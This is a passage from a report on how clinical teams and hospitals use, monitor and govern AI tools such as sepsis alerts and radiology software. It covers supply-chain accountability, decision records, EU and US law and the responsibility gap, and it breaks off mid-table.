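Transactive memory mattered at Duke because the physician knew how the patient looked and the nurse knew how the tool tended to behave. Neither could have used the score well without the other. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows, so each had a reason to ask what the other knew.

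A machine makes both kinds of understanding harder. A colleague who hasn't examined the patient will usually say so. Sepsis Watch could produce a score without any sign that the record lacked something important, so somebody on the team had to know what information the software never received. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026), an opinion article, adds that a team may never see information the software does hold if nobody knows to ask for it. It cites an earlier experiment in which members of teams with AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task. To counter this, Shaikh and Eppich want training exercises to begin with a briefing on the AI's role and known limitations, and to include cases in which the AI is wrong.

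There is some evidence that teams can learn transactive memory. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying* describes emergency department staff who improved at it after a simulated trauma case, and whose teams also performed better, but the study did not involve AI. Existing tools for rating clinical teamwork don't cover AI either. The three that Shaikh and Eppich name were designed for interaction between people and don't assess how well a team questions or overrides software.

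The moment an alert fires is a poor time to teach staff. In the trial reported in *lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, researchers attached short sepsis lessons to an alert for nurses. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lessons 30 times.

Showing information to the whole team may help more. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* found that shared screens improved teamwork and task performance in simulations, but found no evaluations in real workplaces. Duke's physicians had no such screen, so they depended more on how well the nurse explained the alert.

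### Speaking up

*Speaking up* means voluntarily voicing a concern or suggestion to someone who may be able to act on it. Junior staff often hesitate because they doubt their own knowledge or fear conflict with colleagues. AI could make speaking up easier by giving them output they can cite.

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues looked for this effect in *Human-AI teaming* (2023), a study of 180 intensive care physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. They randomly assigned the participants to 45 teams of four, and each team treated a mannequin in one of three simulated emergencies, such as septic shock. The AI was Autovent, a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient, and every participant had at least six months' experience with it.

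An observer coded 9,850 events from the recordings, including each time someone searched the ventilator's data, asked a colleague for information, proposed a diagnosis or voiced a doubt. Two physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment. The 22 teams that scored above the median did not do any of these things significantly more often than the other 23, but they did them in a different order. In the table below, a value above 1.96 means that the second behaviour directly followed the first more often than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means that it did so less often.

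| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the ventilator's data, then proposed a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Searched the ventilator's data, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In one example, a clinician doubted a colleague's diagnosis and rejected it, citing the breathing pattern on the ventilator and the sound of the patient's right lung. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may worry less about personal blame when they speak "on behalf of the AI". They also warn that staff may hide behind the technology and keep their own, equally valid doubts to themselves.

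The result for doubts is more convincing than the one for diagnoses. Bienefeld and colleagues didn't directly test whether the two groups of teams differed, but dividing the gap between two values by the square root of 2 gives a rough check. This comes to about 3.0 for doubts, which is unlikely to be chance, and only 1.0 for diagnoses. But the study was observational, so good teams may be better both at using a ventilator and at disagreeing, without one causing the other.

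The negative values for colleagues don't show that asking a person discourages doubt. The analysis covered only the next coded event, and one question to a colleague may often be followed by another. The ventilator also supplied data without naming a diagnosis. If it had named one, a clinician with a different idea would have had to contradict that diagnosis as well as the team.

The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of a hospital AI system that raised a sepsis alert for a patient. The charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, told a nurse called Hart to give the patient intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. The patient's kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician happened to overhear the argument and prescribed dopamine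 instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one person's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But in this case the alert had the opposite effect from the one in the simulation. It strengthened the more senior nurse's position, and the person who made the decisive observation had to go against both the nurse and the alert. The team had the knowledge it needed, but someone with the authority to change the treatment learned of it only by luck.

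### How many "team" studies observed a team

Bienefeld and colleagues observed several people working together, which is less common in research on "human-AI teaming" than the name suggests. In 27 of the 86 papers that Shi and colleagues read, the "team" was one person and one AI system. Fourteen of those 27 still described their results using terms such as teamwork or coordination. Only 23 papers studied several people working as peers, and five studied clinical workflows or relations between experts and clients.

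From titles and abstracts, the researchers expected 74 of the papers to offer direct evidence about people working with AI. After reading them in full, they kept 38. Of the other 36, they judged that 16 could help explain a mechanism but not support the main claim, 12 were background or theory, and 8 did not make clear who had worked with whom. Four runs of two language models, also using titles and abstracts, all agreed on who was working with whom in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the researchers' reading of the full text.

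These counts don't show how common the problem is across the field, because Shi and colleagues chose papers where they expected misleading comparisons. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because only 24 of the 86 papers had more than one coder, and those coders often disagreed about the human arrangement. One pair agreed on 9 of 16 papers and another on 7 of 15. This disagreement also suggests that many papers describe their teams poorly.

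The reliance rates for radiologists and dermatologists come from experiments on how individual physicians responded to advice on a screen. A physician who hears the same advice from a nurse, along with the nurse's reading of the chart, might follow it more or less often, and these experiments can't show which.

### Design choices and what they cost in time

A hospital first has to choose who receives the output. Suppose that in Duke's arrangement a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, reading the chart and phoning a physician, who spends three minutes on the call. If one alert in five is correct, each real case takes 50 minutes of nursing time and 15 minutes of physician time. If alerts went straight to a physician who needed five minutes to check each chart, each real case would take no nursing time but 25 minutes of physician time. These durations are illustrative, and a hospital should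 measure its own.

Specialist nurses get to know the tool well because they see so many of its alerts. WellSpan Health, a US hospital group, also uses a central team of remote nurses, who assess the patient's data and then advise ward staff, according to AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023). Remote nurses can't see the patient, however. A bedside nurse might have noticed a catheter like the one Hart saw, but has other work to do when the alert arrives. Society of Hospital Medicine's *A Real-Time Monitoring Innovation for Sepsis Screening and Early Management* describes how a rapid response nurse at Tampa General Hospital can read the chart, talk to the bedside staff or assess the patient. That lets the nurse save the slower checks for doubtful cases.

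When an alert goes to the whole team, no single person has to pass it on. In the trial described in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team all received the alert, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. Each alert therefore interrupts at least two people. The nurse and physician can also both acknowledge an alert without speaking to each other, and each may assume that the other is dealing with the patient.

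A randomised trial called SEPTIC should provide better evidence on whom to alert, but its results do not appear to have been published. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry describes four groups, in which the alert goes to nobody, to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, or to both nurses and prescribing clinicians. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists 25,668 participants, and Veeva's companion entry for inpatients lists 12,284. The trial uses a simple rule-based alert, so its findings may not carry over to a tool whose output needs more interpretation.

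The hospital also has to decide whether staff record an opinion before they see the output. This is easy with scans, because the radiologist has a definite case to judge, and it takes little extra time if the radiologist was going to read the scan anyway. It can also keep junior staff from repeating a senior colleague's view, provided they record their own before the discussion.

Physicians often have no earlier opinion to record when a sepsis alert arrives. Duke's model updated every patient's risk each hour, which no physician could do. The nurse could describe the patient and ask how worried the physician was before mentioning the risk category, which would add perhaps half a minute to the call. But the physician would already know the system had flagged the patient, because that was why the nurse had phoned.

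Finally, staff need to know what to do when they disagree with the AI. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 26. At three minutes a scan, a second radiologist could settle those in 78 minutes, whereas rereading all 100 would take five hours. However, nobody would recheck the two scans that both the radiologist and the AI got wrong. The second radiologist should read each scan before learning either answer, or the reading will be less independent.

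Ward staff can settle a disagreement by meeting. In one older alert system, described in *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis*, clinicians were instructed to gather at the bedside within 30 minutes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, includes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which an alert prompted a nurse and physician to meet briefly when a patient's score crossed a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be very similar, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of the effect. Among these patients, the alert and meeting together reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points.

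The same review describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which a visible alert for septic shock made almost no difference to treatment (39.0% and 38.9%). The two studies concerned different conditions and outcomes, so they can't show that the huddle was responsible for the better result, but they give hospitals a reason to test the huddle as well as the alert.

A rule for cases like Hart's could let any nurse who has examined the patient pause a treatment and call a physician. The delay could harm a patient who needs the treatment, so the rule should set a time limit for the physician's answer and let the nurse pause only the disputed step. For example, antibiotics could go ahead while the physician decides about fluids.

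Nurses may also need a way to challenge a physician who dismisses an alert. The workflow that Sendak and colleagues describe has no step for this, although staff could raise concerns with the monthly committee. An automatic second call would mostly waste time when four in five alerts are false. A better rule would let the nurse ask another physician when something in the chart supports the alert, but the nurse would need time to read the chart first.

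## Testing, monitoring and error review across organisations

Ward staff can follow rules like these only if someone has written them, set aside time for them and kept the software working. Organisations are responsible for this work, and several usually share that responsibility for a single tool.

### The supply chain behind a tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' records and suggests follow-up tests. A software company developed the tool, but the text comes from a language model that an AI laboratory, the *model supplier*, runs on its own computers. The laboratory then replaces the model with one that leaves out allergies more often. The doctor still sees a fluent summary, and the software company may learn of the problem only when a customer complains.

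In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe organisations linked by flows of data that together produce a result none of them fully controls. This is the problem of many hands, but among separate companies with contracts and trade secrets between them. Each company can usually see whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*.

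| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it needs to tell the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How it trained and tested the general model | The model, its updates and its withdrawal | Known weaknesses, and changes before they happen |
| Developer | How it built the product and on whose data it tested it | The display, the default threshold and product updates | Test results, unsuitable uses, and the version in use |
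| Adopting organisation | Its own patients, records and staffing | Where staff use the tool, its local settings and when to stop | Local results, known limits and whom to call |
| Professional | The patient, and what was on the screen | The decision in each case | An explanation for the patient |

Information also has to travel back up the chain, with professionals reporting errors to the hospital and the hospital passing those reports to the developer. The regulator is outside the chain. It knows what the developer submitted and what people have reported since, and it decides which products may be sold. It needs to warn hospitals about known faults, but it rarely sees how they use the tools.

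Some tools pass through fewer organisations. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had tools from the company that supplied their electronic records, and half used tools they had developed themselves, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from ONC, the US government's health IT office. A hospital that develops its own tools is both developer and adopting organisation.

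Even honest suppliers can fail to pass on a warning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: companies keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' products work together. Better disclosure helps with the first. To find the other two kinds of risk, somebody has to test the assembled tool where people use it, and the adopting organisation is best placed to do that.

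Hospitals may also lack the power to demand information, because they may depend heavily on a supplier that has thousands of customers and hardly depends on any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues point out that suppliers who run the software themselves keep control after the sale. These suppliers' contracts often let them change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often these problems occur. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have still documented relatively few of the relationships between companies in AI supply chains.

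### From purchase to retirement

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) starts with a phase in which the organisation justifies the use of AI, before it turns to vendors and contracts. The clinician who wants the tool should write this justification, since otherwise the hospital may buy a product and then look for a problem for it to solve.

Procurement staff then need evidence from the tool's developer. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, which includes both clinicians and industry. The guidance advises hospitals to ask how the developer tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients. It also recommends that, before signing the contract, hospitals discuss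 who will monitor the tool. The contract should state how much notice the hospital gets of an update and who keeps the logs, because the hospital will have less bargaining power once its staff depend on the product.

Hospitals can find it difficult to test a tool on their own data. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people in the US and UK, including eight radiologists and eight radiation oncologists (a group in which they include medical physicists). A UK radiologist said procurement rules let the hospital score a vendor's evidence but gave it no real way to test the tool on its own data. Several interviewees said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trials. Another interviewee had met a radiologist who believed that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements for sale, meant the tool would work on the hospital's own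 patients.

A data analyst and a clinician doing local validation need to choose their cases carefully. On the high-risk ward in the earlier example, 30% of alerts were correct and 1.2% of patients without an alert had the condition. Checking 50 patients with alerts and 50 without, at ten minutes each, would take about 17 hours. The 50 alerts would give the positive predictive value to within about 13 percentage points. The 50 patients without alerts would include less than one missed case on average, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. To estimate it, the team should start with patients who turned out to have the condition and count how many the tool had flagged. A hospital that skips local validation is relying on results from patients elsewhere, as users of the original Epic sepsis model did.

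A governance committee usually approves the tool. It should state in writing what the tool is for, which threshold applies, who owns it within the hospital and how poor its results can get before staff stop using it. IHI's *AI Governance* similarly recommends deciding the minimum benefit and maximum risk of harm to accept. Committees differ in how strict they are. One of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said their committee rarely rejected anything and mostly asked for better documentation, partly because colleagues might bypass a committee that said no too forcefully. The same person said some committees elsewhere act as a "toll booth" and aim to reject tools they don't expect to be useful.

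Even a lenient committee is better than none. A US radiologist described a department that had added AI tools one at a time until it had five and wasn't really tracking the quality of any of them. Nobody had ever made a decision about the tools as a group.

Department heads should arrange training, using material from the developer and results from the local tests. Staff need to know what the score means, what information the tool doesn't receive and what to do when they disagree with it. Without training, they will form their own theories about how it works, like the TREWS users who thought the system only checked fixed limits. Involving staff before the launch also helps. A radiologist said that clinicians at one UK hospital hadn't been consulted about a stroke-detection tool, and that some switched it off.

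After launch, a tool's performance can change, or *drift*, as the patients, scanners, record-keeping or software change. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend checking a tool more often the more directly it affects decisions about patients. The simplest check is to count alerts, which doesn't require knowing which patients were ill. The general ward in the earlier example had 107 alerts per 1,000 patients. Chance would rarely move that count outside about 88 to 126, so a month with 160 would be a reason to investigate. The cause might be a faulty update or a bad flu season.

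The number of patients a tool flags can look normal even when it flags the wrong ones, so someone also has to follow up diagnoses. Hospitals often haven't settled who should do this. One clinical scientist told Ganesh and colleagues there was little point in planning the monitoring until people agreed whose job it was. Some interviewees thought it belonged to each department, others to the National Health Service or an independent body, and one US radiologist's hospital trusted vendors to report performance. In their review of emergency-department tools, Saleem and colleagues found that research projects also had weak plans for monitoring drift.

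Somebody must also have the power to suspend the tool. Otherwise, each nurse and doctor has to decide for themselves whether to keep trusting the alerts. A committee that meets monthly can't respond promptly when an update goes wrong on a Saturday night, so the hospital could let the senior clinician on duty switch the tool off immediately and leave the decision to restart it to the committee. Staff then need a routine for working without it, because a ward that has stopped doing its own sepsis checks may be less safe without the tool than with a mediocre one.

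Organisations can easily forget to retire an old tool because it causes no sudden problem. More than 100 organisations still had the original Epic sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. A tool's owner should set a date for deciding whether to keep it and, before switching it off, check whether other software uses its output. The hospital must also keep old records readable, since complaints may come long after the contract with the developer ends.

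### How much of this hospitals do

ONC's figures come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. They cover hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning tools that classify patients or give them a risk score.

| Task | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
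| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

If the columns' percentages are all based on the same group of hospitals, only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they did not do each task, and far more were unsure. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. Someone elsewhere in the hospital may have tested the models, but a doctor who wanted the results might have trouble finding them.

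Hospitals reported these figures themselves in a survey with a 51% response rate, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a careful study to a look at the vendor's dashboard. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites lower figures from an earlier study: 61% of hospitals using AI had validated accuracy locally, and 44% had tested for bias on their own data. That study used 2023 data, but ONC's figures for the same year were already 80% and 73%, so the difference doesn't show rapid progress. The two analyses probably counted different things. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them locally, which makes sense because they have the staff to do it and no vendor to rely on.

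In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model, but in banks each group has a different task. If a hospital's committee, department head and IT staff all have the same task, each can assume that another has done it. Several people can take part in testing a tool, but one named person should have to report the result.

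Committees have become more common. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* reports a 2025 survey in which nearly 70% of health systems' finance chiefs said they had some AI governance structure, up from 40% a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes such groups setting data policy, vetting vendors and choosing products. These tasks mostly come before a tool goes live. A radiation oncologist in the UK told Ganesh and colleagues that so much effort went into initial approval that later surveillance was an afterthought.

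Volunteers often do this work. Ganesh and colleagues call them "governance entrepreneurs", clinicians who set up committees and write policies because they think somebody should. Some hospitals use medical students and trainees for testing. Volunteers can start this work, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the tool is in use, and trainees move on. Most of the US interviewees worked at academic medical centres and none at a hospital with few resources, so conditions at other hospitals may be worse.

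In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals' use of AI, which covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The certification doesn't assess individual products (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*). A patient can infer that a certified hospital has a process for checking its AI tools, but not that a particular tool passed.

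### The decision record

To review a decision later, people need to know what happened at the time. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on an earlier proposal by Cobbe and colleagues called *reviewability*, which means recording suitable information throughout the process, starting with the problem the organisation wanted to solve. The committee's approval covers that first stage. For each decision, the record should contain:

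- the version of the model and product, and the threshold and other settings in force
- the input the tool received, including anything missing
- the output, with the time it was produced
- what the user saw, and when
- what the user did
- the reason for an override

The system's output and what users were shown need separate entries because they can differ. Sepsis Watch calculated a percentage, but the nurse saw a red card and the physician only got a phone call. A reviewer who looked only at the stored percentage would misunderstand what information the nurse and physician had when they made their decisions.

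The hospital should store the AI's original output, because running the case again later may not reproduce it. The supplier may have replaced the model by then, and even the same language model can give different answers to the same question. If the supplier has the only copy of the logs, the hospital also needs the supplier's cooperation to investigate an error that might be the supplier's fault.

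If a doctor has to write a reason for rejecting the tool's advice but can accept it with one click, accepting becomes the easy choice at the end of a long shift. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way record-keeping reshapes the practices it is meant to document. A hospital could keep the written reason short and ask for one in a random sample of cases where the doctor accepted the advice. Those reasons would also show whether doctors who agreed with the tool had looked at the case.

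### Taking one error through review

In the CT case, where the radiologist missed a bleed that the software had flagged, reviewers should assess the radiologist's judgement last, because they first need to know what the radiologist had to work with. The findings below are invented to show how a review might go.

The reviewers begin with the model. Its flag was correct, but the log shows that 95 of the last 100 flags from the same scanner were false. Radiologists had learned to expect false alarms at that threshold, so the model's settings contributed to the error.

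Next they compare the data in the patient's record with what reached each system. The referring doctor had written that the patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding more likely. The hospital's software had dropped that note before the request reached the radiologist. Reviewing only the AI tool would miss this fault, which has nothing to do with AI.

To test the interface, the reviewers mix the scan with normal ones and show them to other radiologists who don't know the outcome, because knowing that there was a bleed makes it much easier to see. With the original screen, which showed only "abnormal", six of ten radiologists miss the bleed. When the software outlines the suspicious area, one of another ten misses it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the display mattered.

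The time stamps show a fault in the workflow. The radiologist had the scan open for 40 seconds, with 60 more scans waiting, because nobody had replaced a sick colleague.

Most of the radiologist's colleagues would probably also have missed the bleed on that screen. The remaining question about the radiologist's judgement is why they dismissed a warning of something so dangerous without asking anyone. If the hospital had a rule requiring a second opinion, the radiologist broke it; otherwise, the hospital should write one.

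Each finding goes to whoever can act on it. The hospital can change the threshold, repair the transfer of notes and arrange cover for absences. Only the developer can change the display, and it should tell its other customers about the problem, since their radiologists use the same display. Somebody should check a few months later whether the changes worked. Reviewers can't determine precisely how much of the harm each of the five kinds of fault caused, since any one of several changes might have prevented it.

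### Incidents that nobody reports

A review like this happens only if somebody notices an error and connects it with the tool. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient safety events. Staff would enter them in the existing incident system, and the hospital would share them without names through an independent body, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization. The FDA has separate reporting channels for regulated devices. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) says hospitals also need to define who is responsible for each tool's risks throughout its life, since nobody may act on a report if nobody is responsible for it.

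Reporting to the independent body is voluntary. The guidance presents this as a way to learn from errors without a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Voluntary reporting can bring in reports that hospitals would otherwise withhold, but it can't show how common AI errors are, because a hospital that files more reports than others may just be more honest. People interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues wanted a neutral collection of data on how products perform, and said that fear of liability and reputational damage were obstacles to sharing that data.

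Some errors are also hard to recognise. When a tool fails to flag a patient, the case looks to staff like an ordinary late diagnosis. Nurses could not have calculated from the patients on their own ward how many sepsis cases the original Epic model was missing. Finding that out took a large study, published three years after the model's release. When a doctor correctly rejects a tool's bad advice, nobody is harmed and there may seem to be nothing to report, but a hundred such rejections would reveal a faulty tool.

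AI output can also burden people who weren't meant to use it. A UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about a physician who saw an AI result indicating a haemorrhage after a radiologist had found none. The physician insisted on a middle-of-the-night call to a specialist at another centre to confirm that there was no haemorrhage. Nobody was injured, so an incident system built around harm might never record the episode.

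Hospitals could find more of these cases by searching each month for patients with a serious diagnosis and no earlier alert, and for clusters of overrides. This search uses the same decision records as an individual review and doesn't depend on a busy person filling in a form.

### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes much of this work a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices and certain systems for courts, policing and access to public benefits. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it.

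Article 26 covers adopting organisations, which the Act calls deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Such oversight may still miss errors, as the evidence on reliance showed.

The Act's logging rules require less than the decision record described earlier. They list minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a diagnostic tool's log need not show what the doctor saw or why they disagreed with it. Deployers must retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A cancer missed at screening may not be found for two years, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could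 have none left to review.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

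Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act because an organisation that put a general AI service to a high-risk use would take on the developer's duties, including some about training and testing that it could not fulfil, while the company that controlled the model might have none. The final Act partly addresses this. A hospital that used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would still become the "provider", but Article 25 requires the original company to cooperate and supply information. This requirement does not apply if the company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company can do this with one sentence in its terms, so the hospital should read them before using the chatbot for triage.

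The US has no comprehensive federal equivalent. Palmieri and colleagues write that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated tools with no physician involved, and that it would need a much larger budget to cover all AI in health care. When a physician is involved, the checking therefore tends to fall to the hospital instead of the regulator, even though the physician may be unable to check much. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices after launch, but the request does not require anyone to measure it.

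The Joint Commission's guidance fills part of the gap. Palmieri and colleagues noted that hospitals did not have to follow it to keep the accreditation they need to bill insurers, but that courts may consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires. The Coalition for Health AI also proposed private laboratories that would test tools for many hospitals. The Biden administration agreed with the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. The concern is that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the largest vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

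### Who controls an agent

These arrangements are meant for tools that give advice and wait for a person to act. An agent can open records, send messages and prepare orders in one run, so the hospital also has to decide what the agent may do without approval. By October 2026, hospitals were disputing this with the laboratories that build the most advanced models. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describing "a standoff" over who would be responsible for the agents and who would control them. He said hospitals feared that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

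Tanner's article quotes nobody from a laboratory or a hospital, and Anderson leads an organisation that works with both sides. The article is good evidence that the two sides disagree, but it doesn't show what either has offered. The American Medical Association released its own governance framework for agentic AI the same month (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

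The AI laboratory and the hospital each have a reasonable claim to some control. The laboratory can see how its agents behave across many customers and may spot a fault before any hospital does. The hospital knows its patients, and owes them care and confidentiality whatever the contract says. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under this approach, the hospital would decide which records an agent may open and which actions need a clinician's approval. The laboratory would be responsible for the model's behaviour within those limits, and would give notice before changing the model.

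Both organisations should be able to stop the agent, but only the hospital should be able to widen its permissions. Stopping the agent partway through a task may leave a test unordered while the doctor believes it was ordered. The hospital should therefore receive the agent's log as the work proceeds, along with a list of unfinished tasks, and someone should be assigned to take them over.

### Whether small organisations can afford this

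Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of these hospitals could run an independent bias audit or monitor performance continuously, and expect them to rely on vendors' assurances. Duke spent about 8,000 hours of staff time on Sepsis Watch. If every hospital had to put in that much time, small ones would go without such tools. Their patients might lose the most, because a good tool helps more in a hospital that has no specialist on duty at night.

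Small hospitals need to share the work of monitoring AI tools even if they have the money to do it alone, because each sees too few cases. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. A hospital that sees 50 patients a year with the condition can estimate sensitivity only to within about 11 percentage points, so after a full year it couldn't be confident that anything had changed. Ten such hospitals that pooled their cases could estimate it to within about 3.5 points.

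Palmieri and colleagues make a similar argument about waste. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of each doing a full assessment of every doctor's competence, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. A shared body could test each new version of a product, look for bias in large groups of patients and publish the results. It would have to be independent of vendors, and hospitals would need to send it their data. Until one exists, a group of hospitals, or a larger hospital nearby, could do some of the same work. Some people whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed wanted the National Health Service to monitor tools centrally, which should be easier in a national system.

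Other tasks have to stay local, but they cost less. A small hospital can check that the right data reach the tool, count alerts each month, name someone responsible for the tool and make sure someone on every shift can switch it off. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI say that a hospital doesn't need a separate AI team and should use its existing safety and quality structures where possible. The coalition's slides for community health centres, hosted by CHCANYS, an association of such centres in New York State, include free templates and checklists. In them, the coalition acknowledges that these centres have little power to negotiate with vendors. Buying as a group might give them more.

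A hospital that can't manage even the local tasks could still use AI for scheduling or billing, where mistakes are usually easier to reverse. It should find a partner before using a tool that warns of sepsis or bleeding. Otherwise, its staff will be accountable for advice that nobody at the hospital has checked.

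## How responsibility for errors is assigned and how that changes behaviour

An error review can establish what went wrong without settling who is to blame. Suppose a chest X-ray tool marks an image as normal. The radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow behind the patient's heart, but sees the tool's result and reports nothing unusual. The shadow is a cancer, and it has spread by the time doctors diagnose it a year later.

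The developer's latest update had made the tool worse at finding cancers behind the heart, and the developer hadn't tested for this. The hospital installed the update without checking it. The hospital had also cut the time for reading each X-ray to 90 seconds when it bought the tool.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person's contribution rather than blame the organisation or whoever is in charge. He used a causal criterion (whether the person's conduct contributed to the harm) and a volitional one (whether the person acted knowingly and freely).

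People can use either criterion to excuse themselves. The developer could say that the radiologist's report, not the tool, caused the delay. That excuse is weak, because the company sold the tool to influence such reports. The radiologist could say that nobody had mentioned the update and that 90 seconds was too short. Those excuses are better, but the radiologist did see the shadow and could have asked for a CT scan.

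According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson gives most of the responsibility to the people who design an institution and some to its junior members. He judges the junior members by what an average person in their job could have done in the circumstances. If most radiologists would have dismissed a shadow on a scan after 90 seconds and a reassuring result from the tool, the managers who set the reading time deserve more blame than the radiologist who dismissed it.

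Braham and van Hees divide Thompson's problem into responsibility voids, where several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, and fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the missed cancer is fragmented: the developer is responsible for the tool's wrong result, the hospital for the rushed reading and the radiologist for dropping a suspicion. If the patient asked all of them what happened, each could answer honestly but explain only part of it.

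### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that if the machine learns, neither of them can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

The argument fits the missed cancer poorly. The tool changed because its developer released an update, which the developer could first have tested on cancers behind the heart. Epic's sepsis model and the Transpara mammography software also changed through new versions. Responsibility doesn't require predicting how the tool would classify this particular image, which nobody could have done. A driver who ignores worn brakes is responsible for the crash even if he couldn't predict at which junction they would fail. Smith, Birchley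 and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, call the outputs of such tools "foreseeably unforeseeable" because a developer may not know which errors will occur but knows that some will.

A gap in responsibility is more plausible when everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the developer had tested the update and disclosed that it missed one in ten of these cancers, the hospital had confirmed the figure, and the radiologist had looked carefully and seen nothing. Nobody would then deserve blame for the missed cancer. The same is true when a doctor working without AI misses a cancer that no reasonable colleague would have seen. The patient may still be owed an explanation, and perhaps compensation, even if nobody is to blame.

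Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. They argue that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm. This describes the missed cancer well, and it means the patient can question several parties. But it doesn't settle how much each party should answer for, and each can blame the others.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that there are gaps but distinguish four kinds, with different causes. Matthias described only the first.

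| Gap | What is missing | In the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves the blame | Nobody deserves it, if everyone took reasonable care |
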